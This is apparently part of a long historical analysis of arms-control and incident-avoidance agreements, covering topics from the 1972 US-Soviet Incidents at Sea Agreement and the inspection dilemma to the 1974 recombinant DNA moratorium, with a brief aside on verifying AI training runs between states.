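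Both sides finished late. The United States completed its cuts in 2003, five years after its original deadline. In 2004 Russia announced that it had eliminated 75% of the Soviet tactical stockpile and was almost done. Six months later it declared that the initiatives did not bind it, but Sokov and Potter think it continued the cuts anyway and finished two or three years later. In 2018 Moscow called the initiatives "fully relevant". The Washington Times (2020) reported an American finding that Russia was not keeping all its pledges, but a later American assessment, described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, found it in compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* gives two figures for Russia's tactical warheads in 2026, "up to 2,000" from an American admiral and 1,477 from independent analysts. It also quotes a State Department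 report that found no sign of a large increase.

The idea for these cuts predated the coup. The American Joint Staff had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery, which it considered expensive, troublesome and largely obsolete, but the Pentagon's civilian policy staff had strongly opposed the idea. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s. After the August coup, the timetable and the balance between supporters and opponents changed. Corin says that Bush's package went further than Scowcroft and the military chiefs had previously advocated. Even then, the civilian staff insisted on keeping some naval warheads that the chiefs' draft would have eliminated.

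Sceptics argue that both countries would have made the same cuts anyway. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the weapons Russia had promised to dismantle were obsolete and due for scrapping. If so, T was barely above R, and the initiatives are a poor test of whether the threat of retaliation can restrain anyone. But the danger was in 1991 and 1992, and a weapon due for retirement in five years could have gone missing before then. The coup probably explains the timing of the cuts much better than their size. The danger was also smaller than it looked from Washington, because by early 1991 the Soviet military had quietly brought its tactical weapons back to Russia from every other republic except Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

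Attempts to repeat the method were less successful. In 2001 President George W. Bush offered to cut the American arsenal by two-thirds without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, agreed to match the cuts but wanted a binding treaty, and the two countries signed a very short one with no means of verification. In 2013 President Obama proposed a joint declaration lowering the limit on strategic warheads by about a third. Moscow refused to discuss it without also discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Neither offer followed a shared scare, and both concerned weapons that the two countries still valued.

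### Pledges not to destroy satellites

A Russian test prompted a newer set of pledges. On 15 November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its defunct satellites with a ground-launched missile. The impact left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their docked spacecraft. In April 2022, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of such missiles and called on other countries to make the same promise. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea that December by 155 votes to 9. By the end of 2023, 37 countries, including the United States, had made the pledge.

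Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. These three and the United States are the only countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles of this kind, so only the United States has given up something it had shown it could do. It gave up little, because the pledge still allows it to keep the missiles and run tests that hit nothing, and it had already destroyed a satellite in 2008.

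No country carried out a destructive test in the three years after Harris's announcement, though the pledge had not become a treaty. That record is weak evidence that the pledge restrained anyone, because eleven years also passed without a destructive test between the American one in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019, when there was no pledge. The pledges' one real strength is that a country could not hide a violation for even a day or two, because anyone with a good tracking radar can see the debris.

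### Why inspections make treaties rare

Rivals could make many more agreements if they could see everything as clearly as they can see a shattered satellite. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why they don't, is incomplete, because a government that wants to prove its good faith can let inspectors in. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

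Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough for the watching state to catch cheating soon, or the other will cheat. It must also reveal little enough that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If catching cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no agreement is possible, even if both states would gain from one.

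Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, the two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. The condition for repeated games gives the same result. Perfect inspection reduces L to zero, so d^L becomes 1 and the inequality holds even when T is 21. But this assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to the race. A state that expects to win the race outright may not, and Daley points out that such a state would have no reason to accept monitoring.

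In the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. The limits held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The powers reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. A factory could switch from civil to military aircraft, so only intrusive inspection would have worked. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", as Britain did not want France to discover how few reserves it had.

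Similarly, a proposed freeze on nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but the SALT talks produced a strategic arms agreement in 1972, once satellites could count the launchers. Satellites were not enough to verify the 1987 treaty eliminating land-based intermediate-range missiles, because the missiles moved about on trucks. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil, so the negotiators settled for less. Under the American proposal, a sensor outside a factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

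Iraq suffered most for refusing to be open. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and his bodyguards' offices. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and inspections thorough enough to clear him could also have revealed information useful for killing him.

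Coe and Vaynman rely on their own reading of what officials feared, and there are other explanations for some failures. In the talks on a comprehensive test ban, Khrushchev's fear of spies fits their theory, but it is hard to see why three inspections a year would have been safe and the seven Washington wanted in early 1963 intolerable. Daley stresses that neither number came from a seismologist. American opponents of the ban argued that the Soviet Union might muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and they treated the bare possibility as decisive. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* cites Schelling's point that rivals who would both gain from a deal still compete over its terms, which may explain part of the gap between the two numbers. Coe and Vaynman answer the political explanation by arguing that hawks can block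 a treaty only because the other side will not allow enough inspection to satisfy them. That is plausible in general, but it assumes that some level of inspection would have satisfied them.

Daley expects the same problem if the United States and China ever agree to declare their largest AI training runs. The data centres are big, use a lot of power and depend on chips from a few suppliers, so they are easier to monitor than a biology laboratory. But inspectors who check how a country uses its chips also learn how fast it can mobilise them and where its bottlenecks are. AI can help inspectors detect forbidden runs, but it can also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking records. Daley therefore thinks better monitoring may make agreement harder.

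### Agreements without oversight

Many governments sign arms control agreements without solving the inspection problem. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by whether they provide for independent verification, self-reporting by states, only consultation, or no oversight. Agreements with no oversight are the largest group, at nearly 40%. Wan and colleagues call these agreements fragile, but they do not compare how long agreements with and without oversight lasted.

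Arms agreements without formal oversight have a mixed record. The naval treaties had no inspectors but worked for more than a decade because rivals could monitor each other through spies and newspapers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no verification system, and the Soviet Union breached it with a vast secret weapons programme. Laboratories are much easier to hide than battleships. A count of agreements without formal oversight does not distinguish those that rivals can check for themselves from those that nobody can check.

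Verification does not stop governments from leaving treaties. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had already suspended data exchanges while saying that it would respect the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). In September 2025 Putin said that Russia could go on respecting them after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Satellites can still count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile, which New START's inspectors used to check.

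## 1967–2025: military incidents and rules for avoiding them

Rules about how opposing forces behave when they meet avoid most of the trouble over inspections, because the crews involved can see violations for themselves. Rivals should find such rules easier to accept than arms limits, and a close call should sometimes be enough to prompt them. But clashes that killed more than a hundred airmen led to no rules, and the most successful agreement of this kind came after two collisions that caused only minor damage.

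### From the Sea of Japan to the Moscow summit

On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer Walker and a Soviet destroyer collided in the Sea of Japan. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) shows that American and later Russian publications named the wrong Soviet ship, an error that became known only in 2005. A second collision followed the next day. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, thinks both were probably accidents, since many Soviet captains had little experience of close manoeuvring. The political reaction was more dangerous than the damage. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, said that future guidance to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet Navy, answered that it was "not hard to imagine what might happen" if warships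 started shooting when they collided.

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval officers negotiated in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Gorshkov and John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, five years after the collisions.

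On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making low passes near the American carrier Essex, killing its whole crew. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that this crash brought matters to a head and led to the talks. But the American proposal was already two months old by then, and the Soviet Union did not accept it for another two and a half years. An encyclopedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, instead cites serious collisions in April 1970 and October 1971. The April 1970 collision fits the timing of the Soviet acceptance better than the crash does, as does a November 1970 collision between the British carrier Ark Royal and a Soviet destroyer, in which two Soviet sailors died.

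The timing of the naval agreement also fits the politics of the period. The superpowers had begun talks on strategic arms in 1969, and an article for the U.S. Naval Institute counts the naval agreement among nearly a dozen that they signed at President Nixon's Moscow summit. The summit probably set the deadline for dealing with the collisions. To finish in time, the Soviet negotiators gave up their demand for fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, on a promise that the two sides could return to it.

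The naval historian David Winkler, quoted by Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), describes a series of "mostly one-sided air duels" between 1945 and 1960 that killed more than a hundred American and Soviet aviators. Those deaths led to diplomatic protests but no agreement. Many of the clashes began when American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to find Soviet radars, according to a review published by Air University. Rules to make such flights safer would have protected a practice that Moscow wanted to stop. By the late 1960s, however, the Soviet navy sailed worldwide, and it and the American navy shadowed and harassed each other, putting crews on both sides at risk. This shared risk explains the 1972 agreement better than the amount of harm does.

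Agreement could take years even when both sides had faced the same danger. A British carrier was in the fatal collision of 1970, but Britain did not sign its own incidents-at-sea agreement with the Soviet Union until 1986.

### What the navies promised, and whether they kept it

The 1972 agreement requires captains to stay well clear of the other side's ships and not to hinder their formations, especially when aircraft are taking off or landing. Ships and aircraft may not simulate attacks on the other side, ships may not shine lights on the other's bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over its vessels. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any activity at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft. Captains can use a special set of signals to explain what they are doing. Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on complaints, and the navies meet every year to review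 the record.

The agreement does not cover submarines. According to Griffiths (2000), in *Maritime Aspects of Arms Control and Security Improvement in the Middle East*, its full title refers to incidents "on and over" the high seas specifically to exclude them. The United States had insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, so the rules did not cover some of the most dangerous encounters at sea.

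Before the first annual review in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his American delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) reproduces his instructions, in which he also asked the delegates to accept that "the Russians could be right". Both navies already had photographs and logs of each encounter, so they could settle a complaint without seeing inside each other's bases. This approach is a practical answer to the inspection dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe. The 1973 meeting also led to a protocol that forbids simulated attacks on non-military ships.

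The two fleets had their first serious test that October, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident, according to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012).

The meetings continued even when relations were much worse. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of eight violations around one ship, the Harlan County, which it had sent to observe exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review in Moscow. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how a Pentagon legal adviser argued against postponing because the review existed to deal with violations, and skipping it might let Moscow claim that the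 United States had broken the agreement. The Americans went but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital. Soviet officers kept reminding them that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean airliner KAL 007, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet ships then hampered the American and Japanese recovery effort, but the harassment stopped after the United States protested under the agreement. At the next review, one American admiral found the Soviet officers anxious to save the agreement. Another member of the delegation thought they valued it because it set their navy apart from the other Soviet services.

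Figures on incidents are scarcer than anecdotes. Pedrozo repeats another author's estimate that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's later book, mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and Soviet, Russian or Chinese forces. The book runs to 2016, so that is about seven a year. At 40 a year, the superpowers alone would have passed 300 within eight years. Either the two counts use different thresholds for what counts as an incident, or the number kept falling steeply.

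Part of the fall in incidents might have happened without the agreement. The Vietnam War had drawn the fleets close together, but the United States left it in 1973, and Soviet captains gained experience. But the friendlier relations of 1972 had long since collapsed by 1985, when John Lehman, then US Secretary of the Navy, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman's earlier account of the reviews is better evidence for the agreement than the totals are. He said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, it stopped, and when the Soviet side objected to how American fighters approached its bombers, the Americans changed their procedure.

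The meetings have not been quite annual. Alberque and colleagues find gaps in 1994, 2004 and 2014, while the U.S. Naval Institute article describes breaks of several years. EU Reporter's *INCSEA Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas* (2017) records reviews in June 2016 and July 2017, when Russian aircraft were again making low passes over American ships. One flew within 200 yards of the destroyer Porter at more than 500 knots. Russian officials have again asked for the fixed distances that their predecessors gave up in 1972, and the US Navy still refuses to agree to them.

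### False alarms and the autumn of 1983

Unlike an incident at sea, which the ships' crews can see, a false warning of missile attack appears on one side's screens, and the other side may never hear of it. On 9 November 1979 the American air defence command in Colorado saw signs of a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. Fighters took off before radars and satellites showed that nothing was coming. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip twice produced warnings in which the number of missiles kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines.

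The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain about the 1979 alarm, which the press had reported. The United States built a separate site for testing its warning software and improved the system's error checks. It made these changes to protect itself, and no new agreement with Moscow followed. A 1971 agreement already required each side to notify the other immediately of unexplained missile incidents or interference with warning systems, but its terms did not clearly cover an attack that appeared only on one side's computers.

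On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. The Soviet authorities kept the episode secret, and it became public only in the 1990s, so, like the near launch aboard B-59, it could not have led to a joint rule.

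Six weeks after Petrov's decision, NATO staffs held Able Archer, a yearly rehearsal of the procedure for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 version used a new message format and periods of radio silence. Soviet intelligence officers abroad already had orders to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. During the exercise, the Soviet Union raised the alert level of some air units in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Germany, noticed the activity and advised against raising the alert level of Western forces in response.

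Whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack is still disputed. In 1990 an intelligence advisory board to the American president concluded that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without knowing it. The board relied heavily on the air alerts and on reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. American intelligence agencies had judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and that much of their alarm was propaganda. The historian Simon Miles, working from Warsaw Pact archives, argues that Moscow knew a good deal about Able Archer and treated it as an exercise. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior member of the Soviet general staff at the time, later said he did not remember Able Archer.

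The alerts are evidence of caution, but commanders may take precautions against an attack they think very unlikely. Alarm among some officers in Germany is more plausible than a war scare in the Politburo. But if Perroots had responded to the alert with one of his own, it might have mattered less whether the Politburo shared the officers' alarm.

The effect on Ronald Reagan is just as hard to isolate. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them, and in January 1984 he gave a very conciliatory speech. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that policy reversed in these months and that the war scare played a large part. But in January 1983 Reagan had already approved a strategy that included negotiation, and that February he had a long private talk with the Soviet ambassador. In October he had watched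 *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that depressed him, and he had also been briefed on the American nuclear war plan. His diary entry does not mention Able Archer, and the fullest reports of Soviet fear seem to have reached him only in 1984. Those reports may have strengthened a change he had already begun.

The agreements that eventually dealt with these dangers also have origins before Able Archer. Alberque and colleagues show that in November 1982, a year before the exercise, Reagan sent Moscow proposals for advance notice of missile tests. Moscow's first move after the exercise, in December 1983, was to refuse to schedule further talks on strategic arms because of new American missiles in Europe.

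Progress came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and his arrival explains the timing better than the Able Archer scare does. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up centres in Washington and Moscow for exchanging notifications. In May 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. A third agreement, in 1989, required two weeks' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. That agreement would probably not have covered Able Archer, which rehearsed orders rather than bomber flights.

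### Deliberate collisions and dangerous activities

In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones off the Crimea. The American ships were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters, and the Soviet government regarded this as a military provocation. The 1972 agreement could not have prevented the collision, since both governments had ordered their ships' actions. According to Griffiths, the agreement helped keep the confrontation under control because the captains could tell each other what they meant to do. Four months later, at the annual review, admirals discussed the incident and made recommendations to their governments. About a year later, the governments agreed on a common interpretation of the rules for passage through territorial waters.

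Armies had no equivalent of the naval agreement until June 1989, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities. It covered forces that stray into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers and interference with command networks, and it allowed the two sides to set up areas of special caution. The clearest earlier incident was the death of Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer whom a Soviet sentry shot in East Germany in 1985. In the four years between the shooting and the agreement, Gorbachev changed Soviet policy and the two countries' top officers began to meet. The naval agreement also gave the two countries a model.

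### A rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian officers mistook it for a missile from an American submarine, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. The 1988 agreement didn't apply to the launch because it covered only American and Soviet missiles. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. How close Russia came to retaliating is uncertain.

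A shared warning centre might have fixed the problem of the lost notice, because officers from both countries would have looked at the launch together. Giving more notice would not have fixed it. Yeltsin and President Clinton promised in 1998 to exchange warning data, and in June 2000 the two governments signed a plan for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. It was to run around the clock with 16 Americans, 19 Russians and 62 Russian support staff. The two countries would share data on each other's missile launches and, in later phases, on more types of missile and on launches by other countries.

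The centre never opened. Talks on implementing the plan stalled in 2001, when George W. Bush became president and gave priority to missile defence, which Russia opposed. The two sides also disagreed about funding, taxes and legal liability. They tried again under Barack Obama but gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 2008 Bush told Vladimir Putin that he was worried a misread test launch could lead to nuclear war, but there is no sign that the conversation led to any action.

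Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined notification agreements last while broad and intrusive ones fail. They find no reported disruption of the 1988 agreement since it took effect. The comparison supports their view, though timing also helped the modest agreement, since the superpowers signed it as relations were improving. The larger plan needed money, staff and years of goodwill, which left time for an unrelated dispute to end it.

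States sometimes agree on rules before an incident occurs. In October 2015, weeks after Russia began bombing in Syria, American and Russian officials signed a memorandum to keep their aircraft apart there. No collision had occurred, but both sides saw the risk. Russia suspended the memorandum in June 2017, but the two sides soon resumed using it.

### The United States and China after the EP-3

China and the United States signed a maritime safety agreement in 1998, before their worst collision. Like the Soviet-American agreement, it provided for yearly consultations. According to a later article for the U.S. Naval Institute, American officials avoided the words "incidents at sea" because of their Cold War associations. The two sides also left out the special signals that American and Soviet captains had used to explain themselves.

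On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days. Griffiths finds that the 1998 agreement appears to have done nothing to prevent the collision or resolve the crisis. The two sides later held special meetings under the agreement, in Guam in September and in Beijing in December, but produced no new rules for aircraft.

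Officers and scholars later argued over whether China and the United States should copy the 1972 agreement. Griffiths thought it reckless to leave the two countries in a position where an honest mistake at sea could start a political crisis. Pedrozo opposed a copy, partly because it would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and perhaps its budget. That is a weak reason to accept a higher risk of collision, but his objections about law and scope are harder to answer. He says most of the Chinese ships and aircraft that harassed American vessels between 2005 and 2009 belonged to civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not bind. China also disputed the right of American forces to gather intelligence within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Like Moscow in the 1950s, Beijing wanted the flights to end, so making them safer would not have satisfied it.

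In April 2014, Pacific navies adopted a non-binding code for unplanned encounters at sea. A draft had existed since 1996, before the EP-3 collision of 2001. In November 2014, Presidents Obama and Xi announced two memoranda, one on notice of major military activities and one on behaviour when ships meet. The two governments added rules for aircraft in September 2015, more than fourteen years after the collision. By then China had more to gain from shared rules because its navy was operating farther from home. In the summer of 2014, it had sent an intelligence ship to watch American-led exercises off Hawaii. Both governments also had more recent close encounters in mind, including one between an American cruiser and a Chinese ship in December 2013.

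The new rules did not settle the dispute over surveillance, and compliance was poor. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur near a disputed reef. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* calls the existing understandings "ambiguous and voluntary" and suggests that the near collision might persuade the two countries to make them binding, but it did not. The Pentagon later counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

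The channels for discussing such incidents also proved easy to close. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China held military exercises around the island that SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) calls unprecedented. It also cancelled maritime safety meetings, annual defence policy talks and planned calls between regional commanders with the United States. American officials had kept their naval meeting with Moscow after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because they saw it as the place to complain. China treated its meetings as a favour that it could withdraw, even when the risk of an accident was rising.

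Most of the channels reopened after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, the maritime safety meetings in April and contact between regional commanders in September. Later that month China notified the United States and other countries before it test-fired an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. Alberque and colleagues see this as a promising shift, because China has long resisted a formal agreement with the United States on such notice. However, this was a single voluntary notification, and China has not promised to repeat it.

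### India and Pakistan

South Asia has several notification agreements, though few of them followed an accident. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In February 1999, in Lahore, they signed a memorandum agreeing to notify each other of ballistic missile tests and of any nuclear accident. They also promised an agreement on incidents at sea, an idea that Griffiths traces to 1991, but they never concluded one. Pakistani troops were already moving into positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir, and within three months the two countries were fighting there, near Kargil.

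That August an Indian fighter shot down a Pakistani naval patrol plane near the sea, killing all 16 people on board. Six months earlier, the two countries had promised to write rules for avoiding such incidents. Neither the promise nor the shootdown seems to have been enough to overcome the new hostility between them.

The missile agreement came in October 2005, during a period of regular peace talks. It requires at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests and keeps launch sites and target areas away from the border. In 2007 the two countries added an agreement on accidents involving nuclear weapons.

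On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew about 124 kilometres beyond the border and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed no one. Neither agreement covered the incident. The 2005 agreement applies only to tests of ballistic missiles, and the other applies to nuclear weapons, which were not involved as far as anyone has shown. The two armies had a hotline, but India publicly admitted the mistake only two days later, after Pakistan had announced the crash. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own and dismissed three air force officers.

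Extending the notification agreement to cruise missiles would not have stopped the launch, but a duty to report any accidental missile launch at once would have addressed the real danger, that Pakistan had to guess what was coming. The two governments made no such rule. They had hardly any regular political dialogue after 2019, when India revoked the special status of its part of Kashmir.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days after militants killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Indian officials said their forces fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. A stray missile that week would have been far harder to explain as a mistake than the one in 2022. On 10 May Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing. The military hotline they used dates from 1971, so it was not a result of the 2022 BrahMos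 accident.

### Incidents and rules compared

Delays in the table run from the incident to the signing of the rule.

| Incident | Harm | Rule that followed | Delay | Used in the next crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-American air clashes, 1945–1960 | More than 100 aviators killed | None in that period | – | – |
| Sea of Japan collisions, 1967 | Dents and damaged guardrails | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | 5 years | Yes, in 1973 and 1983 |
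| American false alarms, 1979–1980 | None | No new joint rule; technical repairs | – | – |
| Soviet false alarm, September 1983 | None | None; the event was secret | – | – |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | None | Notification centres, 1987; missile-launch notice, 1988; notice of bomber exercises, 1989 | 4 to 6 years | Launch notices continued through later crises |
| Shooting of Major Nicholson, 1985 | One death | Dangerous Military Activities agreement, 1989 | 4 years | Unclear |
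| Black Sea collisions, 1988 | Minor damage | Common interpretation of passage rules, 1989 | About a year and a half | Unclear |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | None | Joint warning centre, agreed in 2000 | 5 years | No; it never opened |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | One death | Rules for ships, 2014, and aircraft, 2015 | 13 to 14 years | Poorly observed; China suspended related talks in 2022 |
| BrahMos launch, 2022 | Slight property damage | None | – | An older hotline helped end the fighting in 2025 |

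## 1974–2017: close calls in laboratories and nuclear plants

Unlike rival navies, rival laboratories and companies usually share a government, a main funder or an insurer that can enforce the rules they agree on. This can make restraint easier to sustain, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a laboratory is holding back because it fears an accident or because it fears losing a grant.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

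In 1974 biologists halted some of their own experiments although nobody had had an accident. They had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different species. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy to a telephone call in June 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, had told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, rang Berg to object. That autumn, after consulting other scientists, Berg postponed the experiment.

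The closest thing to a near miss had come earlier, when researchers found the monkey virus SV40 in some lots of polio vaccine that manufacturers had grown in monkey kidney cells. By 1973 there was no sign that the vaccine had changed cancer rates among the several million people who received it.

Berg's postponement did not bind other researchers. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two pieces of bacterial DNA, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Their method was simple enough for many laboratories to copy. It had not harmed anyone or come close to doing so, but the biologists at the conference took it as a warning and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy gave the job to Berg.

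In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. The eleven signatories, including Cohen, acknowledged that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

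The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) both call the moratorium "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories to check, and Berg was not a neutral judge, but the claim is plausible for university science. As Fredrickson explains, biologists earn credit by publishing a full account that others can confirm, so a laboratory that broke the moratorium could not have claimed the discovery without revealing the breach. The claim cannot cover military laboratories that published nothing, such as those of the secret Soviet weapons programme.

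The moratorium ended at a conference at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, some 60 of them from outside the United States, along with 16 journalists who had agreed to file nothing until it was over. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained negligence suits to them and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their research. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should go on with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions.

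Guidelines replaced the pause partly because a complete halt would have stopped the experiments that could show whether the danger was real. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching containment to the estimated risk. The lowest of four levels required little more than the practices of a good clinical laboratory, and the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Riskier experiments also needed bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The statement still ruled out a few experiments, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

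The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. Congress debated legislation but passed none. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, but this gave it little power over privately funded work.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, during the moratorium. After Asilomar, several groups raced to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's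 laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The strictest rules covered natural DNA from higher organisms, so Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded, avoided them by building the insulin gene artificially.

Berg thought that the Asilomar model would fail in later disputes because they often involve economic self-interest and ethical conflict. He attributed its success to scientists raising the alarm about their own work before an entrenched opposition had formed. Yi's account suggests that self-interest was already present in 1974 but that profits were still some years away. In repeated-game terms, the temptation to cheat was small during the moratorium and grew afterwards. The danger also proved slight, and Berg wrote thirty years later that researchers had done hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented hazard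 to public health. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that rivals can hold back for seven months when they give up little by waiting, but much weaker evidence about how they would handle a long halt with large profits at stake.

### Three Mile Island and the utilities' inspectors

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after further mechanical failures and operator mistakes worsened a cooling malfunction. The owner lost the reactor, but the accident was a near miss for the public. The Option Space reports that the plant released negligible radiation and that nobody died in the immediate aftermath, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

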